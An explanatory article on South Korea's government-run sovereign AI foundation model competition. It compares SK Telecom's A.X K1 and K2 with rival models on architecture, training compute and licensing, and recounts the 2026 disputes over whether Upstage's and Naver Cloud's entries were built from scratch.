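# SK Telecom's A.X and its rivals in South Korea's sovereign AI model competition

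## What is the competition, and who has taken part?

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, an elimination contest to build a large domestic artificial intelligence model. The ministry also calls it the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, and Koreans shorten the Korean name to "Dokpamo". A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Each team in the contest is a consortium of companies, universities and research institutes, and usually goes by its lead company's name.

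Six companies have led teams. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, has entered two models, A.X K1 and A.X K2. Its rivals have been LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, Upstage, NC AI and, from February 2026, Motif Technologies. As of December 2026, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage remain, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

### Aims and the 95 percent target

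The ministry opened applications on 20 June 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. Officials had briefed reporters on the same scheme in February under an earlier name, the "World Best Large Language Model" project. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June, had made AI his leading campaign promise, and Daum News' *S. Korea kicks off national AI team competition for sovereign LLM* presented the contest as the first step towards keeping it.

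The underlying worry was dependence on American companies, which make the most capable models. A Korean ministry or manufacturer that relies on one of these models can lose it through a decision made abroad. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the goal as a model under Korean control, which local organisations could train, alter and run without involving a foreign laboratory. Such a decision came in June 2026, when the US government restricted exports of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* reported that the restriction had strengthened the argument for national models.

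The competition offers only partial independence, though, because the teams depend on processors from the American company Nvidia. Kan and colleagues judge that Korea's own AI chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, still lag in scale and software. A home-grown model protects its users if a foreign company withdraws a service, but not if a foreign government blocks sales of the next generation of chips.

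The ministry set the teams a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models. Only models from the previous six months count, so a Korean model could reach the target in one round and miss it in the next without getting worse. The percentage also depends on which tests the examiners pick. By October 2026 officials had conceded that the AI landscape had changed dramatically since they set the goal, as Lee reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, now speaks of bringing the Korean models closer to the downloadable models in use around the world, which is a lower bar than the frontier.

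### How the models work

The entries are at their core large language models, programs that predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers also measure training data and a model's maximum input length in tokens. In Korean, 128,000 tokens come to about 100,000 words, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*.

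The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of initially random numbers that the model multiplies and adds together at each step. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct next token more probable. The weights gradually come to encode grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In shorter stages that follow, the model learns to follow instructions and to work through problems at length.

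The project requires developers to train their models "from scratch", which means starting from newly initialised weights rather than taking the cheaper option of building on weights that another company has already trained. What exactly counts as "from scratch" became the contest's most bitter dispute.

Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, so describing their size takes two figures. In an ordinary "dense" model, every weight helps process every token. In a mixture of experts, much of the network consists of parallel blocks of weights called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. An expert seldom matches a subject that a person would recognise. Total parameters are all the weights in the model, and active parameters are those used for any one token. A.X K1 has 519 billion total parameters, of which 33 billion, or about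 6 percent, are active.

The number of active weights determines how much computation the model needs, and the total number determines how much memory. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token it processes, so A.X K1 needs roughly 66 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need more than a trillion. The machine must hold all 519 billion weights in memory because the router may select any of them, and at two bytes each they take up about a terabyte.

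An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Korean officials and companies mostly say "open source", a term that in stricter use also covers the training code and information about the data. Downloadable models can still carry restrictions. Kan and colleagues cite the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose developer requires any business that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate separate terms.

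### What the teams receive and what they owe

Most of the state's help is in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic of training. At launch, the ministry planned to give each team 500 GPUs, rising above 1,000 for teams that stayed in the competition. It set aside 157.6 billion won to rent GPUs from private owners until mid-2026, after which the teams would move to machines the government had bought. In August 2025 the ministry set the first allotment at either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*.

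Only Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research drew on that allotment. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had won a separate tender to supply the rented GPUs, and the ministry excluded both from GPU aid until the second half of 2026. In the first round, SK Telecom was therefore a paid supplier to three of its competitors. It trained A.X K1 on about 1,000 of its own GPUs, and Computer Weekly described the result as achieved without government support. That is true of the GPUs, but SK Telecom applied for the state's data, as all five teams did.

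The allotments have since grown. Teams received about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026, and the three remaining teams are due about 1,000 each in the second half. A ministry official estimated that renting that many for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in total, as reported by 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

The ministry planned to spend 10 billion won on jointly purchased data, 20 billion won on broadcast video, and 2.8 billion won per team for building their own data sets. The shared pool includes material from the National Archives, Statistics Korea and the patent office, according to The Korea Times in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry also offered up to 2 billion won a year towards hiring researchers from overseas, which only Upstage requested. Officials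 valued the initial package at about 200 billion won. Kan and colleagues put the government's total budget at about $350 million and call it "a rounding error" compared with what American laboratories spend.

In return, the teams must build their own models and release them for others to use. The share of costs that the government covers depends on the company's size and how much it releases. Every team must include undergraduate or graduate students. Each also had to submit a plan for contributing to the nation, which counted in the selection. Upstage promised to offer AI services to the public over three years and to reach more than 10 million users. SK Telecom planned to offer A.X K1 through its assistant app, A. (pronounced "A-dot"), which already had over 10 million subscribers.

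### The five teams of August 2025

Fifteen consortia applied, and ten passed a document review. On 4 August 2025 the ministry announced the five winners: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It eliminated Kakao, KT, Konan Technology, the science university KAIST and Motif Technologies at this last step. Motif returned to the competition within months.

SK Telecom says it has worked on language models since 2018. Its model family is called A.X, and its consortium has eight members. SK Telecom (2025) described what each corporate partner contributed to A.X K1, while Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected* listed fundamental research as the universities' role.

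| Partner | Business | Role in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Krafton | Video games | Research on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text |
| 42dot | Vehicle and mobility software | AI that runs on the device itself |
| Rebellions | AI chips | Korean-designed processors for running models efficiently |
| Liner | AI search | Retrieval of expert information, to improve accuracy |
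| SelectStar | Training data | Building and checking large data sets |
| Seoul National University, KAIST | Universities | Fundamental research |

The description of the corporate roles comes from SK Telecom's own press release, which does not specify how much of the training each partner did. More than 20 other institutions, including the memory-chip maker SK hynix and other SK affiliates, signed letters of intent to try the model in their own work. After the first round, SK Telecom added two more university laboratories, one at KAIST and one in the mathematics department at Seoul National University, according to its *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*.

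LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's AI laboratory, develops the EXAONE models. Its partners include the group's telecoms company, LG Uplus, its IT services company, LG CNS, and the chip designer FuriosaAI.

Naver Cloud belongs to Naver, which runs the country's main internet portal. Naver Cloud's model family is HyperCLOVA X. It proposed an "omni" model, a single system that would understand and generate text, images, audio and video, and brought in the American start-up Twelve Labs to help.

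Upstage, which makes the Solar models, led the only team made up mainly of start-ups. Sung Kim, a former professor who had run Naver's Clova AI team, founded the company in 2020.

NC AI had separated from the game company NCSoft earlier in 2025. Its existing models are called VARCO, but it entered the competition with one called VAETKI. Its broad consortium included the state electronics institute ETRI, the steel group's IT arm POSCO DX and the broadcaster MBC, and aimed to build models for particular industries.

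The five teams overlapped in membership. KAIST belonged to all of them except LG's, and had also led a losing bid of its own.

### Entries and exits

| Date | Event | Teams then in the contest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | Applications open | None yet | Asia Business Daily |
| 4 August 2025 | Ministry selects five teams | SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, Upstage, NC AI | Asia Business Daily |
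| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI leave after the first evaluation | SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage | SK Telecom and press reports |
| February 2026 | Motif Technologies joins | SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage, Motif | Press reports |
| 18 August 2026 | Motif leaves after the second evaluation | SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage | Press reports |
| February 2027 (expected) | Ministry chooses the finalists | Two of the three | Lee |

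The ministry had planned to remove one team every six months. The first evaluation was due in December 2025 but took place in January 2026, a few weeks after the five teams had presented their models in Seoul. The ministry removed two teams: NC AI, which finished last, and Naver Cloud, which it disqualified over the originality of parts of its model.

That left a vacancy, and the ministry held an extra call to fill it. Motif and Trillion Labs applied, and Motif won narrowly, according to DigitalToday's report on the ministry's briefing. Motif had spun out of Moreh, a Korean maker of AI infrastructure software, only in February 2025, and Kan and colleagues put its staff at under 30. For the contest it assembled 17 organisations, including Moreh, several universities and the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The ministry gave it 768 B200s and let it develop its model from February to July, so that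 it had as long as the others, who worked from January to June.

Motif was eliminated in the next cut, on 18 August, despite strong results on international benchmarks, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The company accepted the decision but filed an objection nine days later, while ruling out taking part in the third round. 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, interpreted the reversal as a move to protect the company's future model business.

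The date of the final choice has also moved. The government originally planned to hold the third evaluation and name two winners by the end of 2026, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In September 2026 the third round looked doubtful after reports that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold it. Bae replied on Facebook on 29 September that it would go ahead. In October the ministry confirmed that the finalists would be chosen in February 2027, a month before a separate programme for frontier models is due to begin.

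## How do the models compare in size, training and openness?

The first-round models ranged from 8 billion to 519 billion parameters. SK Telecom's A.X K1 was the largest, more than twice the size of LG AI Research's K-EXAONE and five times that of Upstage's Solar Open 100B. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) list the specifications of these three models.

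| First-round model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context length (tokens) | Input | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 519B | 33B | 128K | Text | Apache 2.0 |
| K-EXAONE | 236B | 23B | 256K | Text | LG's own terms |
| Solar Open 100B | 102.6B | 12B | 128K | Text | Solar licence |

Naver Cloud and NC AI did not compete on size. Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B has 32 billion parameters, and its omni model, which also handles images and sound, has 8 billion. NC AI's VAETKI has about 100 billion.

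LG more than tripled its model to 750 billion parameters in the second round, making it the largest in the competition. LG AI Research released the weights on 31 July 2026 and called the model the largest foundation model yet developed in Korea.

| Second-round model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context length (tokens) | Input | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 688B | 33B | 256K | Text | Apache 2.0 |
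| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750B | 37B | 256K | Text | Apache 2.0 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250B | 15B | 1M | Text | Solar licence |
| Motif 3 Beta | 314B | 13B | 256K | Text | Non-commercial (final version: MIT) |

These figures come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and LG AI Research's model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*. The figures for Motif's preview version come from *Motif 3 Beta Alis MLX 8bit*, which documents a conversion of the model for Apple computers.

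A model's stated context length can exceed the length of the inputs it was trained on. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens but lists its context length as 128,000. It trained A.X K2 at 128,000 tokens, and the model can reach 256,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales the numbers marking each token's position.

### How SK Telecom built A.X K1

SK Telecom fixed its computing budget first and derived the model's size from it. The engineers assumed that they would have 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 75 days, and that each chip would sustain 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second:

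1,024 chips × 75 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.84 × 10^14 ≈ 2.55 × 10^24 operations

They then used scaling laws, formulas fitted to many smaller training runs that predict how a model's performance depends on its size, data and computing budget. For a given budget, a model with more active parameters has to learn from fewer tokens. Inactive experts add little computation, so a model with many total parameters but few active ones made better use of the budget. SK Telecom chose 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. This was not quite the most efficient use of training compute, but the company wanted a model that stores a lot of knowledge and runs fast.

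The model has 61 layers. In nearly all of them, a router sends each token to 8 of 192 experts, and one additional shared expert processes every token. The scaling laws favoured somewhat smaller experts, but they assume that the router distributes tokens evenly. SK Telecom chose larger experts, which handle uneven routing better.

Most of the other components came from published designs. A.X K1 uses multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones and draws most heavily on the relevant ones. The model stores a record of the earlier tokens to avoid repeating work, and latent attention compresses that record. SK Telecom also normalised the values in the network both before and after each block of experts, which reduced sudden jumps in error early in training. It tried a form of attention that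 needs less computation because it compares each token only with nearby ones, but dropped it after it behaved unreliably in large trial runs.

SK Telecom used its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. On a sample of general Korean text, it needed 35 percent fewer tokens than an OpenAI tokenizer. Korean text therefore takes less computation to process, and more of it fits into the same context length.

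The first training configuration ran at 95 trillion operations per second per chip, a quarter of the assumed rate. Splitting the model across the chips differently raised this to 261 trillion. Switching to FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, raised it to 289 trillion, and a further software change raised it to 302 trillion. This was still below the assumed rate, so after several days SK Telecom expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips. The figure of "about 1,000 GPUs" in press accounts applies only to the start of the run, which lasted about 73 days.

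The model was trained first on 7 trillion tokens of general material, then on 1.66 trillion of harder and cleaner text, and finally on 600 billion that included long documents and whole code repositories. Web pages fell from 53 percent of the mixture in the first stage to 33 percent in the last, while mathematics and worked reasoning, both absent from the first stage, rose to about 9 and 8 percent.

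Users can choose whether A.X K1 answers directly or writes out a long chain of reasoning first. Many developers offer this choice because reasoning improves answers to hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones. SK Telecom made two copies of the pretrained model, then trained one on direct answers and the other on reasoning. It merged them by averaging each parameter, with a weight of 80 percent for the reasoning copy and 20 percent for the direct one. SK Telecom worked out this ratio with its partner Krafton.

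The merged model sometimes answered in the wrong mode, for instance by reasoning at length when the user had asked for a short reply. SK Telecom therefore trained it further on prompts paired with both kinds of answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Answers lost points if the markers around the reasoning were misplaced.

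### What changed in A.X K2

A.X K2 is essentially a wider version of A.X K1. SK Telecom raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256, but the router still selects only 8, so total parameters grew by a third while active parameters stayed at 33 billion. The company also replaced K1's double normalisation with Gated Norm, a learned filter that limits extreme values inside the network. The filter slowed training by about 5 percent, but it kept training stable and lets users compress the finished model to 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy.

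A.X K2's largest architectural change is Sparse Gated Attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. A.X K2 adds a small component, the indexer, which scores the earlier tokens with little computation and passes only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones to the full attention step. At 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6 percent of the text. "Gated" refers to a learned control on the output of attention, which counters models' known tendency to put much of their attention on a few uninformative tokens.

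SK Telecom added the indexer, which selects the tokens the model attends to, after training the model with full attention up to 128,000 tokens. It then trained the indexer alone, with the rest of the model frozen, before training the whole model together. Other developers first teach the indexer to imitate full attention over the entire text. SK Telecom instead trained it from the start on only the 2,048 tokens it selected, which was much faster and made a negligible difference to quality. The model's score on a long-document test barely changed when sparse attention replaced full attention.

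A.X K1 and A.X K2 were both trained in FP8, an 8-bit number format, but they scale the numbers differently. A.X K1 used one scaling factor for an entire array, so a single extreme value could make all the others less precise. A.X K2 uses a separate factor for each group of 32 numbers. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another updates the model's weights. The model's scores collapsed when the two programs used different 8-bit formats, but training was stable when SK Telecom matched them.

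SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data for A.X K2, far more than it had time to use, and pretrained on 8.2 trillion. Later training brought the total to about 8.5 trillion. To choose documents, SK Telecom had a large model rate a sample for educational value and difficulty, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those ratings and score the rest from 0 to 4. The minimum score varied by subject, and SK Telecom lowered it for fields full of rare facts because a uniform minimum would have removed those facts. It saved most of the hardest material for later stages.

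SK Telecom selected English web text for A.X K2 much more strictly than Korean. In its main training stage, the model trained on 40 percent of the available English web text (3.7 trillion of 9.1 trillion tokens) and 82 percent of SK Telecom's own Korean web collection (1.12 trillion of 1.37 trillion). A Korean developer with more chips could easily find more English text to train on, but little more Korean web text.

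### How much computation did training take?

A common approximation gives the computation needed to train a model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. To the two operations per active parameter that any use of the model requires, training adds about four for working out how to adjust the parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
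|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33B | about 10T | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| K-EXAONE | 23B | 11T | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open 100B | 12B | 19.7T | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | 33B | about 8.5T | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open 2 | 15B | about 12T | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Motif 3 | 13.2B | 12.5T | 1.0 × 10^24 |

By this measure, A.X K2 took about 15 percent less computation to train than A.X K1, despite being a third larger. It was trained on fewer tokens, and its extra experts do not raise the estimate because the number active for each token did not change.

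The estimate for A.X K1 is about four-fifths of the 2.55 × 10^24 operations in SK Telecom's plan. Using the 9.26 trillion tokens from its three training stages, instead of the rounded 10 trillion, lowers the estimate to 1.8 × 10^24. The hardware sets an upper limit of about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, assuming 1,536 chips ran at their best measured speed for all 73 days. The formula should give a lower figure because it doesn't account for slow early days, interruptions or the comparisons between tokens in attention.

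SK Telecom does not report the total compute used to train A.X K2, but the model's training hardware allows a rough check of the estimate. Pretraining ran on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. To reach the estimated total, each chip would have had to average about 520 trillion useful operations per second, around two and a half times the average for the older H200s used to train A.X K1. That is plausible because the B200's peak speed is a little more than double the H200's. A.X K2 needed only about a third as many chip-hours as A.X K1.

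The totals omit repeated calculations, which matter more for this comparison. To save memory, A.X K2's chips discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, adding about two operations per parameter per token. Including this work raises A.X K2's total to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. A.X K1 also repeated many of its calculations, which raises its total too, so A.X K2's total is probably still no higher than A.X K1's.

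LG's published figure for K-EXAONE, 1.52 × 10^24, matches the formula's result, but LG most likely used the same formula, so the match is not independent confirmation. Comparisons between teams also depend on their tokens being similar in size. Upstage measured token size on Korean office tasks and found an average of 4.41 bytes of text per token for its own model, 4.27 for A.X K1 and 4.12 for K-EXAONE. These differences are too small to change the ranking.

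K-EXAONE 2.0 is missing from the table because LG's model card gives no token count. LG built the model by enlarging the first K-EXAONE and continuing to train it. Upstage also took 2.3 percent of Solar Open 2's weights from its own earlier model. In a trial on a slightly smaller version, the inherited weights reduced the tokens needed to reach a given error from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. The formula counts only new training, so it is less informative for models that reuse earlier weights.

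### Scale or economy

The largest model in the table has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smallest, but the estimates of training computation differ by only a factor of two. The teams divided similar amounts of computation differently between active parameters and training tokens. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 260 tokens per active parameter, Motif Technologies trained Motif 3 on about 950, and Upstage trained its first model on more than 1,600. Upstage had planned to use around 480 B200 GPUs for three months, and concluded that this would be enough to train a model with about 10 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

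All four second-round models are about equally sparse, with 4 to 6 percent of their parameters active at a time, but SK Telecom's and LG's are larger. These two can store more information, but they require roughly two and a half times as much computation per token as Solar Open 2 or Motif 3, and their weights take up more memory. LG's instructions for running K-EXAONE 2.0 call for two servers with eight H200s each. Motif Technologies' model card, *Motif 3*, describes a setup with eight chips.

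SK Telecom's *A.X K2* model card offers a compressed 4-bit version that takes up about half the memory of the standard 8-bit release and runs on four B200 GPUs. A hospital or ministry could therefore run the model on its own premises with a single, though expensive, server.

Upstage focused on long inputs. In three-quarters of Solar Open 2's layers, it replaced ordinary attention with linear attention, which condenses the preceding text into a summary of fixed size. The remaining layers keep ordinary attention, which has access to the exact text. Upstage designed this combination to use about a quarter of the memory and computation that ordinary attention in every layer would need, making a context of a million tokens practical. It wanted that length for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps and have to keep track of what they have done.

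Motif took the most experimental route. Each layer activates 8 of 384 experts. *Motif 3* (Lim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation function, the formula that shapes a layer's output, with separate learned coefficients for every expert. Motif also designed its own variant of attention. Most rivals stayed closer to published components, which lowers the risk of a failed training run but gives a team less to claim as its own.

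### What outsiders may do with the models

SK Telecom has used the Apache 2.0 licence since the first round. The licence lets anyone run, alter, redistribute and sell the model, and covers any patents the developer holds on it. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence and existing notices, and mark any files they have changed.

LG was more cautious at first. Its first technical report described K-EXAONE as a "proprietary" foundation model even though anyone could download the weights, and LLM Stats' *K-EXAONE-236B-A23B*, a listing of model specifications, still gives the licence as proprietary. LG switched to Apache 2.0 with K-EXAONE 2.0, which removed an advantage SK Telecom had held. The new model card still forbids "malicious activities" that would breach LG's ethical principles. Apache 2.0 has no such condition, and it is unclear whether LG could enforce one.

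Upstage's Solar licence permits broad use but requires a company that builds its own model on Solar to keep the Solar name visible on the result. This requirement matters little in a laboratory, but a business selling a product under its own brand may prefer a model without it.

Motif's preview model, Motif 3 Beta, allowed only personal, educational and non-commercial research use, as the Hugging Face user 0ppxnhximxr noted in *Motif-3-Beta-FP8*, a compressed copy that inherited the restriction. Commercial users needed written permission from Motif. The team is out of the contest, but businesses can use the final Motif 3 freely because the company released it under the MIT License, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

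### What the teams disclose

None of these licences requires a developer to explain how it made the model. SK Telecom gives the fullest account of its hardware and training settings, including chip counts, measured speeds, learning rates and designs it tried and abandoned. For A.X K2, it also names its main public data sources, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection of English web text and the multilingual FineWeb2. Others can download these but not SK Telecom's Korean web collection, which the company describes only by size and filtering method. SK Telecom replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders in the data it gathered itself, but left public data sets unchanged.

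LG disclosed K-EXAONE's token count, total computation and main training settings, but described the data mostly by type. Upstage is more open about its synthetic data. Text generated by other models made up as much as 64 percent of the mixture in the later phases of Solar Open's training, and Upstage used only open models to generate it, to avoid licensing problems. For Solar Open 2, Upstage set the synthetic share at 60 percent overall and kept English above 80 percent. It also lists which weights it carried over from the earlier model, component by component. Motif disclosed its token total and broad data categories, and gave extra weight to Korean, legal and financial text.

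The code released with the models is mainly for running them. SK Telecom and LG published modified versions of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and Motif supplies a ready-made software package built on it. Outsiders can use this software to test a finished model but not to repeat its training. The published training records are also limited. The pretraining error curves in SK Telecom's first report come from a 20-billion-parameter trial model, not from A.X K1 itself. Anyone who wanted to check a model's origins had to start with its weights and code.

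## Which models were built from scratch, and how was that disputed?

The ministry ruled in January 2026 that four of the five first-round models met its originality requirement and that Naver Cloud's did not. In the two weeks before the ruling, critics had accused Upstage, Naver Cloud and SK Telecom of borrowing from Chinese models. The dispute was partly about what "from scratch" meant.

### The originality rule

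The competition admitted models that teams had developed in Korea from design through pretraining. It excluded foreign models that a team had only fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes), according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. Cases where a team trained its own language model but attached a part that someone else had trained were harder to judge. Lee (2026) wrote in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that the detailed guidelines focused on the main body of the model and left the rules for the parts around it open to interpretation.

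Officials made the rule more precise as disputes arose. In early January the ministry held that a model qualified if its weights had started at random and the team could show the full training log and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). On 15 January, with the first-round results, the ministry explained that it had judged originality on technical, policy and ethical grounds. On technical grounds, according to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), a team had to train the whole model itself, with its own architecture, data and training process. It also had to control the model free of outside licence restrictions, be open about its sources and comply with open-source licences.

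"Its own architecture" did not mean an unprecedented one. Later that month, a senior official said teams could use open models if they showed distinct development skills of their own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*. Applicants for the vacant place had to prove this with evidence such as loss logs, which record how a model's error falls during training.

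In practice, the ministry's treatment depended on what a team had borrowed.

| What the team borrows | Example | Ministry's position |
|---|---|---|
| A published architecture | DeepSeek's latent attention in A.X K1 | Allowed |
| Code | GLM-4 code in the software that runs Solar Open | Allowed, with credit and within the licence |
| A trained component | Qwen's vision encoder in Naver Cloud's model | Not allowed if the team uses the weights as they are |
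| The weights of a whole model | A fine-tuned foreign model | Not allowed |

### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage presented Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko called it regrettable that a suspected copy of a Chinese model had entered a taxpayer-funded project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

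Ko's main evidence came from layer normalisation, a step that keeps the values passing through a network within a steady range. The step has one weight for each position in the list of values, and these weights usually start at 1 and change during training. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko compared these weights in the two models and found them 96.8 percent similar in some places.

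In a follow-up post, Ko shifted the accusation from weights to code, accusing Upstage of reusing most of Zhipu's training code without saying so at the outset. Ko wrote that the numbers representing individual tokens had nearly the same distribution in both models, but that this was natural because the models had almost the same structure and training code. Even if Upstage had reused the code, that would not have made Solar Open a derivative model under the ministry's rule.

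Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, replied on 2 January by showing training logs and checkpoints at a public session in Seoul. These were the most direct evidence available, because a model trained from random weights begins with a very high error, while a fine-tuned copy starts with most of its ability.

Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 entries and the other model's has about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. The shared entries make up 41 percent of Solar Open's vocabulary and 53 percent of the other model's. Kim said that tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70 percent.

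Ko apologised the next day, explaining that the model's national importance had seemed to justify going public before checking the analysis further. Lee reported in News Space that Ko also conceded that the layer normalisation values alone could not support the conclusion. Bae, the science minister, thanked both executives and said the debate had shown a bright future for Korean AI.

### Why 99 percent similarity can mean nothing

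Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, or vectors, point in the same direction:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²)

The result is 1 if one list is an exact positive multiple of the other. It is also close to 1 whenever the numbers in each list are positive and vary little, even if the variations in the two lists are unrelated.

Suppose that two long lists are independent, and that the entries in each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average product of two matching entries is 1 × 1 = 1. The average square of an entry is the squared mean plus the variance, or 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The cosine similarity is therefore about

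1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

Two unrelated lists thus appear 99 percent similar. With a standard deviation of 0.18 the result is about 0.968, the figure in Ko's accusation.

Subtracting each list's mean before comparing them fixes this and gives the Pearson correlation. It compares only how the entries vary around their list's mean, so the result for independent lists is close to zero. The lists in Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air have 4,096 entries, so chance alone typically produces correlations of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in either direction.

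Upstage made this argument at its session, and Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later confirmed it. Its paper *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* recalculated the comparison and found an average correlation of about 0.01. It also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, in case a copy had shifted the layers. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for layers in different positions, so there was no sign of a match.

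Two controls make the result more convincing. INTELLECT-3, which another developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with that model. Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with both Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air but a correlation of only 0.02. Solar Open's relationship to GLM looked like that of an unrelated model.

Sionic AI still cautioned that these weights were too small a part of the model to settle its origin, and recommended methods that examine more of the network. Kim had argued that, since the disputed weights were only about 0.0004 percent of Solar Open, the other 99.9996 percent was completely different. That does not follow, because comparing one part of a model cannot show what the rest contains. A small part can also reveal copying, as it did with INTELLECT-3. The near-zero correlation and the training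 records were much better evidence for Upstage.

### The code and its missing credit

The complaint about code had more substance. Kim argued that Upstage could not have copied Zhipu's training code because major developers do not publish theirs. That argument did not apply to inference code, the software that runs a finished model, because developers do publish that code. Kim acknowledged that Upstage had used parts of a public codebase from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to make Solar Open easier to run. The Apache 2.0 licence permitted this, and Upstage had corrected its attribution of the source.

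A Hugging Face user then pointed out that the credit was still misleading, because it was for the dense version of GLM-4 while much of the file resembled the mixture-of-experts version. Upstage's maintainers agreed and planned to replace the file with one in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library.

In the library version of Solar Open, Upstage and Hugging Face (2026) defined the expert layers, normalisation and overall model as extensions of the GLM-4 mixture-of-experts code, and took the attention code from Llama, Meta's model family. This code specifies which calculations to perform but contains no trained weights, so two models can run on identical code and have entirely different weights.

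### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

Naver Cloud's case involved trained weights. Its model could process images as well as text, so it needed a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers a language model can use. Developers compared the encoder in HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B with one from Alibaba's Qwen models and found a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent. Unlike Solar Open's, this similarity remained high after correction for the mean. Lee reported a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98 percent.

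Naver Cloud acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had developed the "brain", the part that handles language and reasoning, entirely in-house. It had chosen a proven encoder for efficiency and compatibility with other software, and argued that large technology companies commonly do the same. Naver also had an alternative, its own vision technology called VUClip.

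Critics thought the comparison understated the encoder's work. An encoder also helps interpret an image by picking out which features matter. The model's encoder made up about 12 percent of its parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*.

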